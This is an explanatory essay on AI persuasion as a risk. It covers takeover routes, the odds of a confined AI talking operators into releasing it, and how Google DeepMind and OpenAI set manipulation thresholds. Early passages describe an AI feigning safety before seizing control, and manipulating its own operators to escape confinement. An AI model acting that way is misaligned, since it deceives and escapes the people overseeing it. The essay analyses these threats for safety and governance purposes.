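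Someone also asked what an AI would do with its new power if it still needed humans to run the economy. Another reader answered that it would convince everyone it was safe, speed up the building of robots that could replace people, and then take over. For this to work, the AI would have to keep a great many people convinced for years while researchers who suspected it looked for evidence.

### The case for worrying about better persuaders

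Linch considers superhuman manipulation a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to AI takeover. The AI would need to be clearly better than the best human persuaders, but it would not need hypnotic powers. Linch thinks persuasion is among the most important AI risks, while many people who work on AI safety treat it as just one of many.

Arithmetic partly supports this view, because modest improvements multiply when several people must agree. If the AI's chance of persuading each of three independent approvers rises from 10% to 30%, its chance of persuading all three rises from 0.1% to 2.7%. That makes it 27 times as likely to succeed, though it would still fail 97% of the time. Extra skill matters less when the AI needs only one of many people to agree, because with enough access it could find a helper anyway. If people report its attempts, extra skill matters more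 again, because the AI has to succeed within the first few.

Linch also worries about harms that don't require anyone to help the AI take over. A very persuasive AI could give people false beliefs that make them worse at handling the arrival of superhuman AI. It could also lock in preferences that people would have given up after better reflection. People are unlikely to report these gradual shifts in public opinion, because the AI hasn't asked anyone to do anything suspicious. Other sources of information are a better defence against this than a button for reporting abuse.

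### What intelligence can't supply

Sceptics argue that intelligence can't make up for a lack of means. A chess engine that had to start without its queen and both rooks would lose to a decent club player, however well it calculated. A confined AI has similar handicaps. It can talk to only a few people and may know little about them. Much human persuasion also involves an exchange, as when an employer offers money or a friend offers company, and a confined AI has little to offer.

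Limited access keeps n small in the formulas. Limited information keeps p low for any particular person, and having nothing to offer keeps p low for requests that require a sacrifice. These limits give good reason to expect a confined AI to fail more often than its intelligence would suggest, but they don't make confinement safe. If an AI talks to three operators, any of whom could release it, and each has a 5% chance of giving in, the chance of a release is about 14%.

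The sceptical argument is much weaker for an AI that the public can use. Such an AI may have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom tell it about their work, health and relationships. It can also offer to do people's jobs for them, give them advice and keep them company. If it ran a business better than any human could, the owners of the business would have a strong reason to follow its recommendations. It may still be unable to persuade most people to make a large sacrifice, but it might only need to persuade one of its many users.

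### Where developers draw the line

AI companies have to decide when a model is persuasive enough to need special precautions. Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and if this ability is likely to cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI.

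The company calls the threshold exploratory and does not specify how many people a model would have to affect, or by how many percentage points. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) suggests how the company might test for the ability. In experiments in the United States, Britain and India, researchers studied conversations about public policy, finance and health. They measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether it changed what people believed and did, in some cases with real stakes.

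A lower alert threshold is meant to warn Google DeepMind before a model reaches the main one. The company could still release a model that crossed the main threshold if it judged that safeguards had made the remaining risk acceptable. It recommends protecting such a model from theft by insiders and by well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. It does not recommend the strictest security, reasoning that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself.

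The version published in April 2026 was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (Rijo, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model against the manipulation threshold, with external testing.

A model that could reliably change how large numbers of people voted or invested would probably reach Google's threshold. One that could win over only one person in a thousand might not, since that is hardly a systematic change, even though it could be enough to find a helper. The threshold covers only people misusing the model. An AI that manipulated its own operators would fall under a separate part of the framework, on models that undermine human control. The warning level there depends on whether a model understands its situation and can get round basic oversight,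 and persuasion is not among the criteria.

OpenAI has dropped its thresholds for persuasion. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had a "High" level for content as effective as that of a winning presidential candidate's messaging team. The "Critical" level above it, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was for content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interest. That is close to the middle reading, but an AI could do serious harm well below that level by finding one helper among many people, even if it failed to persuade nearly everyone else.

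OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm is immediate or impossible to undo. The tracked risks are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. The company addresses persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

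Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. thezvi accepts that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but argues that OpenAI still has its own responsibility. OpenAI's criteria make more sense for gradual changes in public opinion, which people can notice and argue against, than for a conversation that gets an engineer to release a dangerous AI, where the harm could be immediate and impossible to undo.

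Manipulation has since reappeared in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules. It lists harmful manipulation among the risks of severe harm, which include contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It sets out three levels of ability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the two documents, no level of persuasive ability would by itself cross a threshold.

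OpenAI says monitoring models after release may address manipulation better than testing them beforehand. Monitoring could catch many failed attempts, which may protect people more than making the model somewhat less persuasive. But OpenAI can monitor only the conversations it has access to, and detecting an attempt helps only if someone can respond before the harm is done.
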